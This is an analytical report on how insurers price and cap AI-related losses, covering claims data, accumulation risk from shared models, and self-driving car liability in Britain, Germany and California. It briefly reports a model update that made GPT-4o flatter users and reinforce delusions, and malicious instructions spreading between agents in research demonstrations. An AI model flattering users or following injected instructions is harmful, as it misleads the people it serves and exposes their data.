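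In an established line such as motor insurance, an insurer can estimate *k* from how much claim rates have differed between groups of drivers. For AI, it has to guess *k*, so two competent actuaries using the same 500 policy-years and the same outside estimate could calculate expected losses that differ by more than a factor of two.

### Why old data loses its value

The credibility formula gives every policy-year the same weight, but a shop's record from three years ago may describe a model the vendor has since replaced. Suppose the 500 policy-years are spread evenly over five years, and the insurer gives each year's record half the weight of the next year's. The 500 policy-years then count as about 194, and the upper bound rises from 0.6 percent to roughly 1.5 percent.

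A steady discount like this suits gradual change, but AI deployments often change abruptly. A chatbot that gains permission to issue refunds might pay out thousands of dollars overnight, and its earlier claims record would hardly help predict the loss. The law can change just as suddenly. If a higher court decided that Section 230 did not protect AI summaries, old defamation claims that ended in cheap dismissals would be a poor guide to the cost of new ones.

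Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine, writing in the Geneva Association's report, points out that it is hard even to choose when to underwrite a model that keeps changing. He adds that a general-purpose model can respond to so many kinds of query, even inside a specialised product, that an insurer can't anticipate every possible incident. Incident rates can also be hard to calculate. Operators of self-driving cars can divide crashes by miles driven, but a shop may not know how many answers its chatbot gave last year, which it would need to work out a similar rate.

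### Heavy tails and small limits

Severity is harder to estimate than frequency when a few huge losses account for much of the total. Actuaries often model such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α. Here *m* is the smallest possible loss, and a higher tail index α makes large losses rarer.

If α is 1, a loss above $10 million is a tenth as likely as a loss above $1 million, but ten times larger. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds the same amount to the average loss. If losses have no upper limit, the average is infinite, so no premium would be enough for unlimited cover.

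A policy limit *L* solves this problem, because the insurer pays only *L* for any loss above it. The expected payment per claim is then *m*(1 + ln(*L*/*m*)), where *m* is the minimum loss and ln is the natural logarithm. With a minimum loss of $20,000 and a limit of $1 million, this is about $98,000, close to the $100,000 in the shop's premium.

The expected payment under a high limit depends on α, which the insurer doesn't know. If α is exactly 1, raising the limit from $1 million to $50 million increases the expected payment only from $98,000 to $176,000, which makes high limits seem cheap.

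| Limit | Expected payment if α = 1.2 | If α = 1 | If α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $74,000 | $98,000 | $139,000 |
| $10 million | $91,000 | $144,000 | $267,000 |
| $50 million | $99,000 | $176,000 | $398,000 |

The highest figure is less than twice the lowest at a $1 million limit, but four times the lowest at $50 million. Claims data would take a long time to narrow the range. With 25 claims and a true α of 1, the estimate of α would usually fall between 0.6 and 1.4.

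A high limit also requires far more capital. Suppose the insurer covers 1,000 shops, expects three claims a year, and α is 1. With a $1 million limit, it pays a full limit about once every 17 years, and that payment equals about three and a half years of expected losses. With a $50 million limit, it pays a full limit about once every 830 years, but that payment equals roughly 94 years of expected losses. The insurer can't check a one-in-830-years estimate against a few years of experience, which helps explain why it prefers to sell the smaller limit.

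CSIS cites four cases as evidence that AI losses vary enormously, from Air Canada's C$812 to Anthropic's $1.5 billion, a span of six orders of magnitude. It attributes all four to the same failure, a system that confidently generates false content, but that failure didn't cause Arup's or Anthropic's losses. The four losses would fall under different kinds of policy, which insurers price separately. The cases are also well known partly because they are unusual. AI losses may well have a heavy tail, but an insurer can't estimate from these cases how heavy it is.

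### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2025) applied them to generative AI and found serious problems with three of the five that Berliner called actuarial: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry, the gap between what the customer knows and what the insurer knows. CSIS names the same three in its main discussion but elsewhere mistakenly replaces average loss with loss frequency.

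| Criterion | What an insurer looks for | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without systematic checks, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
| **Maximum possible loss** | The insurer could survive the worst loss | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt many services |
| **Average loss** | A typical loss is moderate | Fines and misinformation can be very costly |
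| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to estimate | Data is scarce, though it should improve in the medium term |
| **Information asymmetry** | The insurer knows most of what the customer knows | Insurers struggle to verify customers' safeguards |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers the losses and is affordable | Charges for uncertainty may be too high for small firms |
| Acceptable limits | The limit is high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
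| Public policy | Cover is consistent with society's values | Some generated content is harmful or biased |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing |

The Geneva Association calls the exercise "inherently subjective" and accepts that others might set the boundaries differently. It also considers older AI, such as models that only classify or predict, relatively insurable because they do narrow jobs and their failures are easier to measure.

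A policy limit makes two of the three serious problems look less serious for a single policy. It caps what the insurer can lose, so the insurer's average payment is finite even when the average loss is not. But the customer bears everything above the limit, which makes the "acceptable limits" criterion harder to meet. A limit on each policy also doesn't protect an insurer from thousands of claims at once.

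Information asymmetry is different because a coverage limit doesn't show the insurer how a customer runs its AI. CSIS considers this the most fundamental failure and expects the others to become easier to fix once insurers can verify what customers do. Verification would probably help insurers estimate how often claims will occur, since they could separate careful customers from careless ones. It seems less likely to help them estimate the size of claims, because an insurer that knows a customer checks its AI's output still can't predict what a court will award when that output is wrong.

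In the survey, firms that have suffered severe AI failures report more demand for cover than other firms. If they are also the most likely to fail again, an estimate of risk based on the average firm will be too low for the firms that buy cover.

### Testing the model

At an insurance panel reported by The Royal Gazette, an executive named Scarratt asked whether underwriters should study lawsuits or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". Stress tests are closer to the cause of a loss than lawsuits are, but they measure errors rather than the claims an insurer pays.

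Suppose the shop's chatbot writes 20,000 installation guides a year and tests show that 1 percent, or 200, are wrong. The claim frequency is 0.4 percent a year if one bad guide in 50,000 leads to a claim and 2 percent if one in 10,000 does, so the price should be five times as high in the second case. No test of the chatbot can show which rate is right, because the rate depends on how many customers notice the mistake, how many suffer damage and how many of those sue.

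Testing also costs money. An $800 premium leaves $240 for all the insurer's expenses and profit, which won't buy much of an expert's time. A large company's premium could pay for a proper evaluation, but insurers will probably send small firms a questionnaire instead.

Existing tests were not designed for insurers. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, argued in a June 2026 report that current evaluations give more weight to measured performance than to behaviour in real conditions (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). It wants tests that use real-world inputs, include deliberate attacks and are repeated as vendors update their models. Global Reinsurance reports that these tests would measure, among other things, how often a system hallucinates and how consistent its decisions are.

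Gallagher Re's main concern was Mythos, a model that Anthropic released under restricted access. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) describes restricted-access models as a fourth category of frontier model, alongside open-source, open-weight and fully proprietary ones. Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's global head of cyber security, told Global Reinsurance that "if a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." He expects insurers to charge for their uncertainty instead, which would raise costs for everyone.

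The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, analysed Anthropic's Mythos model and published its findings. An insurer could use those findings as an outside estimate, but it couldn't test the model on the customer's own job, which is the test it needs most. A customer with access might be able to arrange that test if its contract with Anthropic allowed it. Restricted access should matter less for the price of ordinary policies, since a business such as a kitchen appliance shop is unlikely to have such a model.

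### Asking underwriters

The Lloyd's Market Association tried to make up for the lack of claims data by asking its members for their opinions. In April 2025 it sent them a 31-question survey about 65 AI loss scenarios, from which they could choose the ones they knew about. It received 144 responses, 94 percent of them from underwriters. Because the responses were spread over so many scenarios, only four scenarios had enough to report on, with between six and 19 responses each.

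Respondents' answers gave each scenario a score out of five for viability (how likely it was) and for magnitude (how much of a typical policy limit it would use). The association multiplied the two scores to get an overall impact score out of 25.

| Scenario | Viability | Magnitude | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a professional's client bad advice | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| An AI malfunction stops a computer system and interrupts business | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
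| A self-driving car injures its passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| A company recalls a product that AI designed or made | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

The last column can't be used to set a price, although it resembles frequency times severity. A viability score of 3 means "plausible", which might be 1 percent a year or 0.01 percent, and a scenario that scores 4 is not twice as likely as one that scores 2. The association says the ratings are not actuarial calculations. Its report also gives two different viability scores for bad professional advice, 2.82 and 2.73, though that scenario ranks first with either.

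Fifty-eight percent of respondents thought a loss from bad advice might reach the full policy limit. At most 19 people answered, so that is no more than 11 underwriters. Many respondents said the questions were hard to answer, partly because they had little claims data.

The survey supports CSIS's view that insurers can't see enough to price AI, but it gives little evidence that underwriters are alarmed. The association found only modest concern, and just 18 percent of responses rated customers' AI risk management as inadequate. Underwriters may be wrong to be this calm, since they know so little about customers' use of AI. They did expect the risk to grow, with 86 percent of responses predicting more AI use within two to three years. When the association published the results in January 2026, its head of technical underwriting, David Powell, said underwriters were already seeing "early indicators"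 of future claims (Lloyd's Market Association, *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines*, 2026).

The Geneva Association recommends that insurers simulate losses while data is scarce. A simulation can combine many assumptions and show which ones affect the price most. But if those assumptions are underwriters' guesses, running the simulation more times won't make them more accurate.

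### Counting lawsuits

Testudo bases its underwriting on American litigation data, which it scans to find where AI liability comes from. An underwriter could learn from past lawsuits, for example, that hiring tools are sued over more often than inventory tools, and charge more to cover them. Testudo's chief executive told S&P Global that it can quote a price within an hour, using high-level facts about the customer's business, its model provider, and how it uses the model.

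Testudo's headline figure, a 978 percent rise, is less useful for pricing because it measures the cumulative total of lawsuits, which cannot fall. If plaintiffs had filed 100 lawsuits every year from 2021 to 2025, that total would still have risen by 400 percent. Other figures do suggest rapid growth. CSIS cites Testudo's figure of 137 percent year-on-year growth in 2024–25, and a Wolfe Research estimate of about 800 AI-related consumer lawsuits against American businesses in 2025, up 140 percent.

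To calculate a frequency from 800 lawsuits, an insurer has to know how many businesses could have been sued. If a million businesses used AI with consumers that year, the frequency was 0.08 percent. If only 200,000 did, it was 0.4 percent. The number of businesses using AI is also growing. Eling, Jia and Wang, in *Insights*, cite a McKinsey survey in which 71 percent of firms used generative AI by early 2025, up from 33 percent two years earlier. Some of the rise in lawsuits is therefore due to more businesses using AI, not to greater risk in how they use it.

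Lawsuits are a fairly good guide to defence costs because insurers have a duty to defend their policyholders. Damages are hard to estimate from lawsuits, since a complaint shows only what the plaintiff wants and the parties often keep the settlement private. Lawsuit counts also omit claims that a company settles before anyone sues, and losses that fall on the policyholder itself, such as a duplicate payment by an AI agent.

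### Recording incidents

Incident databases can include losses that never reach a court. The Stanford AI Index counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from the year before, according to CSIS. These databases depend heavily on press reports, so a deepfake of a finance director is much more likely to appear than an incorrect dishwasher guide. Entries may omit the amount lost, and the incident count, like the lawsuit count, lacks the denominator needed to calculate a rate.

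CSIS proposes that the US government build a better AI incident reporting system at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It would be modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. CSIS calls this the cheapest of its four recommendations and says the other three depend on it, because it would supply the missing data on how often losses occur and how severe they are.

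The aviation system is an odd model for that purpose. It is good at revealing hazards because people report mistakes they would otherwise hide. But reporting is voluntary, and NASA, which runs the system, warns that the reports cannot show how often something happens. A near miss also has no loss to record. An underwriter might learn from an AI version that agents misread approval rules. That would improve the questions on an application form, but it would not help her decide whether to charge $800 or $2,000.

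To price AI risk from claims, an actuary would need the amount paid on each claim and the number of policies or AI decisions behind the claims. Insurers already have much of this information for the policies they sell, and the Insurance Services Office (ISO) has long pooled such records for ordinary lines of business. To build a similar pool for AI, insurers would have to mark which claims involved AI and ask all their customers how they use AI, including the great majority who never make a claim.

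## Many losses at once from a shared model

Better claims records would help an insurer estimate the average AI loss, but would help much less in estimating the chance that thousands of policyholders suffer that loss at once. The records may not include any such event. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for the build-up of many losses from one cause.

### Why a larger pool stops helping

Suppose an insurer has *n* similar policies. The yearly loss on each has a standard deviation of σ, and the losses on any two policies have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always move together. The standard deviation of the average loss per policy is then:

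σ√(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ)

As the insurer sells more policies, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second approaches ρ. With 10,000 policies, the spread is 0.01σ if ρ is 0 and about 0.22σ if ρ is 0.05. If ρ is 0.05, the spread is still about 0.22σ with a million policies, the same as for twenty independent policies.

Even with a correlation of 0.05, a shared defect can cause losses of five times the annual premiums. Suppose the 10,000 policyholders pay $20,000 each, or $200 million a year in total. One in 500 has an ordinary $1 million claim each year, independent of the others. There is also a 2 percent chance each year that a defect in a shared model costs a tenth of the policyholders $1 million each, or $1 billion in total. These invented figures give a ρ of about 0.05.

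In most years the insurer pays about $20 million in claims. In the year of the defect it pays an extra $1 billion, which is five years of premiums. If it had sold twice as many policies, it would have collected $400 million a year and paid an extra $2 billion, which is still five years of premiums.

The defect costs an average of only $20 million a year, or $2,000 per policy, which the premium easily covers. It is harder for the insurer to have $1 billion available in whichever year the defect occurs. There is also an 82 percent chance that ten years will pass without the defect occurring, and by then the insurer may have cut its prices because the business looked profitable.

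Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, according to AI Central. He was more worried that a failure in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims. An insurer's loss from such a failure depends on how many of its policyholders use the model and what they use it for, and the insurer often doesn't know this.

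### How concentrated model use is

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for over 80 percent of deployments. Elsewhere it describes the figure as their share of the market for businesses that reach models through an API, a narrower market that excludes companies running open models on their own machines. The paper also says nobody systematically tracks the share of AI agents that depend on these three providers. The 80 percent is therefore a rough guide to the market, and an insurer can't use it to measure its own exposure.

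A provider's market share can overstate how far one defect would spread. According to the same paper, each provider has several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup works well in an outage, which software can detect, but does little good if the main model keeps running and gives wrong answers.

A list of vendors can also understate concentration. A company might buy its chatbot, hiring tool and bookkeeping assistant from three vendors that use the same model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) applies this point to insurers' own models, noting that buying from several vendors does not diversify errors in a foundation model the vendors share. An insurer that read legal claims with the same model its customers use might misjudge its own losses just as their claims arrived.

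### From one model to many claims

| Route | Example | When losses appear |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | A new version of a model misreads invoices | Within days if work stops; over months if errors are subtle |
| Outage or withdrawal | A provider's service fails or a government orders a model off the market | At once |
| Shared vulnerability | Attackers use one trick against every agent built on a model | Within days of the attacks, with lawsuits over stolen data later |
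| Repeated error in advice | Many accountants' tools misapply the same tax rule | Over years, as clients discover the mistakes |
| Legal ruling | An appeal court makes deployers strictly liable | Pending claims cost more at once; new ones follow over years |

A faulty update can cause harm without interrupting the service. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many people found that it flattered users and could reinforce their delusions. Insurance against outages would not have paid for any resulting harm, because the service was still running.

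An outage causes losses immediately, but most of them stop when the service returns. The withdrawal of a model can last longer. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum describe one case in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report from the cyber risk modelling firm CyberCube. Anthropic's Fable 5 was available for three days in June 2026 before it was withdrawn, and it returned on 1 July after negotiations with the US government. Few businesses can have come to depend on it in that time. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year would cost them far more, and many cyber policies exclude shutdowns ordered by a government.

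A vulnerability in one vendor's software could affect all of that vendor's customers. Researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, a product for building AI agents, that could have exposed customer data from all its agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also describes malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another, but says attacks on this scale have so far appeared only in researchers' demonstrations. It argues that rapid patching makes AI less prone to the slow build-up of claims seen with toxic substances.

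That argument is weaker for repeated errors, because fixing a model doesn't correct the advice it has already given. These errors may be common, since RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation dominates recorded AI incidents. If many shops' chatbots gave the same wrong installation instruction for three years, floods could occur in each of those years. A shop with occurrence policies could claim under all three annual limits. With claims-made policies, most of the claims might arrive in the year when customers discovered the error.

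Spreading policies across providers does not protect insurers against a legal ruling. Unexpected changes in liability law helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

The paper also warns that large numbers of agents could cause losses by reacting to one another, much as trading algorithms have caused sudden market crashes. This could happen even if no single model is defective. The paper says it is too early to estimate how often it might happen or how much it would cost.

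### The CrowdStrike outage

AI has not yet caused a measured loss of this kind, and the nearest measured case is a failure of ordinary software. Based on current claims data, AI would not rank among commercial insurers' 20 largest causes of loss, according to an Allianz Commercial report described in IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026).

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, grounding planes and closing businesses. Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud outages, estimated in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, would lose $5.4 billion directly. It thought cyber policies would cover only 10 to 20 percent of that, or $540 million to $1.08 billion.

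Two other estimates of insured losses were similar. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter put them at $300 million to $1 billion and CyberCube at $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Billions in Damages From CrowdStrike Outage to Go Uninsured* (2024). All three estimates were made in the first few weeks after the outage and are not totals of claims paid.

The same faulty update cost companies very different amounts. Parametrix estimated an average loss of $6 million for manufacturers and $143 million for airlines. Healthcare lost the most of any sector, $1.94 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. An insurer that knew only which customers ran CrowdStrike's software would have estimated its own loss poorly.

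Parametrix attributed the small insured share to large retentions and low limits. For example, an airline with a $10 million retention and a $20 million limit above it would recover only $20 million of a $143 million loss. Beazley, a major cyber insurer, kept its guidance on underwriting profitability unchanged that week, according to The Edge Malaysia (2024). Insurers came through the outage comfortably, largely because their customers bore most of the cost.

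### Scenarios without loss figures

Insurers prepare for hurricanes by simulating storms and calculating what each would cost them. They could do the same for a defect in a shared AI model, but at present they would have to guess how many policyholders use the model, what share of those users the defect would harm, and how much each would lose. If 40 percent of an insurer's 10,000 policyholders use the model, the defect harms a quarter of those users and each loses $1 million, the insurer loses $1 billion. If 60 percent use the model and the defect harms half of them, the insurer loses $3 billion.

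The published work mostly concerns what could go wrong. Guy Carpenter (2024) and CyberCube set out an early framework with two hypothetical cyberattacks assisted by AI. CyberCube's 2026 report goes beyond attacks and sorts AI events into six families:

- legal exposure from a system's design, such as a copyright dispute over its training data
- wrong output that a person then acts on
- wrong decisions that the AI carries out itself
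- physical harm
- attacks that use or exploit AI
- failures in the AI supply chain

The authors consider supply chain failures among the most systemic of these, but give no probabilities or loss estimates for any family.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls for modelling firms to start producing full scenarios. Each would define what counts as one event and estimate the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years, as Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have done for cyber. CSIS concludes that no insurer has yet credibly priced the accumulation risk from shared models.

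### Where the defences fail

An aggregate limit applies to each policy separately, so it doesn't cap how many policyholders claim. In the $1 billion example, no policyholder receives more than $1 million. General liability policies usually cover defence costs on top of the limit, so costs of $60,000 per case would add another $60 million.

A sublimit caps one kind of loss below the policy's full limit. If the insurer capped losses from a vendor's model at $100,000 per policy, it would pay $100 million, half of one year's premiums, and policyholders would bear the other $900 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls today's exclusions and low limits "blunt (but effective)", but they can't be effective for silent coverage, where the policy doesn't contain them and its full limit may still apply to an AI loss.

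The paper recommends that insurers, for now, exclude losses caused by failures in a provider's model. This exclusion would be hard to apply, because without detailed logs an insurer often can't tell whether the model hallucinated or the customer set it up badly. It would also remove much of the coverage buyers want. A shop that rents its chatbot, for example, would have little reason to buy an AI liability policy that excluded hallucinations originating in the vendor's model.

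An insurer can also record which model each customer uses and limit how many of its customers share one. According to CyberCube, a scan from outside can show that a company uses Claude, but not easily what it uses Claude for. The insurer can ask in a questionnaire, but the answers soon go out of date. Even with perfect information, the limit would be hard to meet if a few providers held most of the market. If three providers had 80 percent of the market and an insurer wanted no more than 10 percent of its policies on each, it would have to find 70 percent of its customers in the remaining 20 percent.

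How much a reinsurer pays depends heavily on what counts as one "event". Suppose it agrees to pay losses above $200 million from any one event, up to $500 million. If the 1,000 claims count as one event, the reinsurer pays $500 million, but if each claim is a separate event, it pays nothing because no claim comes near $200 million.

Insurers have fought before over what counts as a single event. Billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Courts often look at whether losses were close together in time and place, but that is little help when a model gives the same bad advice in 30 countries over 18 months. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the contract define what makes several losses count as one, for instance whether similar hallucinations caused by one bad dataset are a single loss.

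A broad definition can work against the insurer. If 10,000 Air Canada passengers had each lost about C$650 and the airline's policy had a C$100,000 retention per claim, the insurer would owe nothing if each loss counted as a separate claim. If the policy treated the losses as one claim, the insurer would owe about C$6.4 million, provided the limit was high enough. The insurer might therefore prefer to count the losses separately under the airline's policy but as a single event under its own reinsurance.

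Reinsurers also face an accumulation problem, because many of the insurers they cover have customers using the same models. CSIS compares the risk to terrorism and pandemics, for which some governments have provided reinsurance.

### Whether AI is worse than cyber

Cyber losses already spread through shared suppliers, as the NotPetya malware did in 2017. A 2024 breach affected at least 100 customers of the data storage company Snowflake, according to Actuarial Review. A Gallagher Re paper, described in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* (Insurance Business), contrasts AI failures with natural catastrophes, which have clearer boundaries in place and time. Natural catastrophes also have clearer boundaries than cyber losses, so the contrast doesn't show that AI is worse than cyber.

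AI outages currently look less dangerous than other software outages. Guy Carpenter's *Assessing the Current Landscape in AI Risk Quantification* (2026) argues that an interruption to the ways businesses now use AI would not necessarily cause a major accumulation of cyber losses. A shop can still sell dishwashers without its chatbot, but it may have to close if its tills crash. A provider can also repair a hosted model centrally, whereas many of CrowdStrike's customers had to fix their computers one at a time. AI outages will do more damage if companies replace staff with AI and have nobody to take over when it fails.

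AI also makes ordinary cyberattacks easier to repeat. In early 2026 an attacker used AI tools to break into more than 600 Fortinet security devices in at least 55 countries. CyberCube reports that the attacker relied on weak passwords rather than a flaw in the devices, so a software patch would not have stopped the attack. Guy Carpenter expects AI to improve defences too, and considers the overall effect on cyber losses uncertain.

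The argument that AI is worse than traditional cyber risk is strongest for wrong output. Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, points out that AI can cause harm without anyone attacking or compromising the system, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. People may follow a plausible wrong answer for years, whereas they would notice a crashed computer immediately. The resulting claims could fall under errors and omissions, commercial general liability, and directors and officers policies. Different departments of an insurer often manage these separately, so the insurer may not add up its total losses.

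A defect in an AI model may affect only some of its answers, and customers use those answers in different ways, so policyholders' losses could be less correlated than they were in the CrowdStrike outage. Insurers can add an AI outage to their existing cyber risk models fairly easily, but those models were not built to estimate what a wrong answer repeated for three years would cost across professional and general liability policies.

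## Motor insurance for self-driving vehicles

AI insurance has developed furthest in motor insurance, partly because crashes are much easier to count than wrong answers. Most countries make motor cover compulsory, insurers can divide claims by miles driven, and small claims are common enough to provide useful data within a few years.

Self-driving cars can make it harder for crash victims to get compensation. After an ordinary crash, the victim shows that a driver was careless and the driver's insurer pays. If software was driving, the person in the front seat may have done nothing wrong. The victim might then have to sue the manufacturer and prove that the software was defective. That requires expert witnesses and could take years, so few people would sue over a £3,000 repair to a car door.

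### Britain's pay-first rule

Under section 2 of Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable to anyone who is hurt. That includes the person who would otherwise have been driving, whose injuries ordinary compulsory insurance does not cover. The victim has to show that the vehicle at least partly caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.

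Section 2 covers death, injury and property damage, but not damage to the vehicle itself or to goods it carries for payment. Liability for property damage is currently capped at £1.2 million per accident, while liability for injuries has no cap. If the victim was partly to blame, the payment falls as it would in a negligence claim.

The insurer can then recover its money from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer or another driver. To recover from the manufacturer, it has to prove negligence or a defect under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, just as the victim would have had to. The 2018 Act therefore moves the slow product claim from the victim to an insurer, which has lawyers and may have seen the same fault in other crashes. If the insurer can't prove its case, it bears the loss.

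Section 2 of the Act makes the owner of an uninsured vehicle liable only if the vehicle is exempt from compulsory insurance because it belongs to certain public bodies or the Crown. If a private owner illegally lets her policy lapse, the section makes nobody liable. The government is working with the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which pays for crashes caused by uninsured drivers, on a way to compensate victims in such cases, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). Some summaries of the Act get the liable party wrong, including one by the law firm HSF Kramer (2018), which stated that the owner would be liable if the vehicle was uninsured.

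### A crash after a missed update

Suppose a car's owner ignores a warning to install a safety-critical software update. A week later, while driving itself at dusk, the car fails to detect a cyclist because of a fault the update would have corrected. It hits him and then a parked delivery van, and the owner breaks her wrist. To use invented figures, the cyclist's injuries are worth £400,000, but a court holds him 25 percent responsible because he had no lights.

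| Loss | Amount | If she had installed the update | Because she missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's injuries, less 25% | £300,000 | Insurer pays | Insurer pays and may recover the sum from her |
| Delivery van | £15,000 | Insurer pays | Insurer pays and may recover the sum from her |
| Owner's wrist | £20,000 | Insurer pays | Insurer may refuse |
| Owner's car | £30,000 | Outside section 2 | Outside section 2 |

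In the middle column, the car is assumed to have crashed anyway. The missed update doesn't change what the cyclist or the van's owner receives. The insurer pays them £315,000. It can claim this back from the car's owner if the policy provides for that, the missing update directly caused the crash, and she knew or should have known that the update was safety-critical. Few car owners could pay that much, so the insurer would probably bear most of it.

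The insurer could also claim against the manufacturer, which would argue that it had already supplied an update to correct the fault. The Consumer Protection Act weakens that defence because it judges a product by how safe it was when the manufacturer supplied it. But the Act doesn't cover damage to business property, so the insurer would have to prove negligence to recover the £15,000 for the van. A manufacturer could avoid this dispute by disabling the self-driving mode until the owner installs the update.

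### What the 2024 Act adds

The 2018 Act applies only to vehicles that the transport secretary has listed as able to drive themselves safely. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces the list with a system of authorisation. Each authorised vehicle will have a company that answers to regulators for its safety, and a licensed operator will oversee journeys in which nobody on board is in charge. The insurer will still be the first to pay the victim.

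The 2024 Act also changes the meaning of "driving itself". At present, a vehicle is driving itself if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it, so people can dispute whether somebody should have been watching. Under the new definition, an authorised self-driving feature has to be engaged, which the car's records can show. Another amendment requires that an "insured person" was using the vehicle. If a friend who isn't on the policy borrows the car, section 2 would seem not to cover a crash, and the victim would have to rely on other rules.

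A separate provision of the 2024 Act protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but it doesn't decide who pays damages.

Most of these changes have not taken effect. The part on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*. The rest is due in late 2027, according to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). Until then, companies can run driverless pilots with listed vehicles if their insurance covers section 2 liability.

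London's first robotaxi service, which Uber runs with technology from the British company Wayve, uses private hire licences instead of the new permits. The law therefore requires a human driver, as Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. Because that driver must supervise the system, the cars are presumably not "driving themselves" under the 2018 Act, and a crash would lead to an ordinary motor claim.

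Once cars drive themselves, who gets paid after a crash may depend on a few seconds of data. An injured person in the driver's seat can claim from the insurer if the system was on, but normally can't claim for her own injuries if it was off. In that case she may also have to pay an excess and lose her no-claims discount, so she has a reason to say it was on. The Department for Transport is considering whether companies should keep records of this data for 39 months, which covers the three years people have to sue over an injury plus three months to retrieve the data. It has also accepted a recommendation on disclosing such data to insurers, but so far has promised only to consider making disclosure compulsory. In late September 2026 the industry was still waiting for the next consultation, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

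### Germany and California

Germany had less to change because a vehicle's keeper was already strictly liable for most harm it causes, whoever or whatever is driving, and victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. Legislators mainly had to decide how much more cover automated driving needed, and they raised the cap on strict liability for injuries in one accident from €5 million to €10 million. The person at the wheel generally can't claim under the strict liability rule for her own injuries, so she would be better off under the British Act.

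California requires a manufacturer that tests or deploys self-driving vehicles on public roads to have $5 million of insurance, a bond for that sum, or proof that it can insure itself. The rule addresses the company's ability to pay, but a victim still has to establish that somebody is liable. Five million dollars would cover nearly all crashes, but perhaps not one that left several people with permanent injuries.

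### Waymo's claims record

The best evidence on what automated driving costs insurers comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs robotaxis in several American cities. The reinsurer Swiss Re led a first study, which found no bodily injury claims over 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to Waymo (2023).

A second study covered 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers compared Waymo's third-party liability claims per mile with a baseline for human drivers, calibrated by zip code. According to the website Human Progress, they drew the baseline from Swiss Re data on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. A second baseline used only newer cars with modern driver assistance.

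| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Reduction against newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 90% |

The study counted only two injury claims, both still open at the time. Allowing only for chance in Waymo's own count, that number is consistent with a true reduction of about 72 to 99 percent. Even a 72 percent reduction would justify a much lower premium.

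Liability claims measure legal responsibility, however, so the study leaves out crashes in which someone else was at fault. Waymo (2024) considers this a strength, because the claims data show that its cars rarely cause crashes. But a robotaxi records each crash from every side. If that footage persuades other drivers to drop weak claims, Waymo's claims will fall by more than its crashes do. Any fall in claims benefits an insurer, even if there are no fewer crashes and other road users are no safer.

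Waymo staff also helped write the study, and Waymo supplied the data on its claims. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work because the claims records are private. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), by contrast, compares automated and human crashes using only public federal data.

### A larger count of crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers, published a larger comparison in July 2026. It covers nearly 50 million driverless miles, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*, and counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo had 1.28 crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

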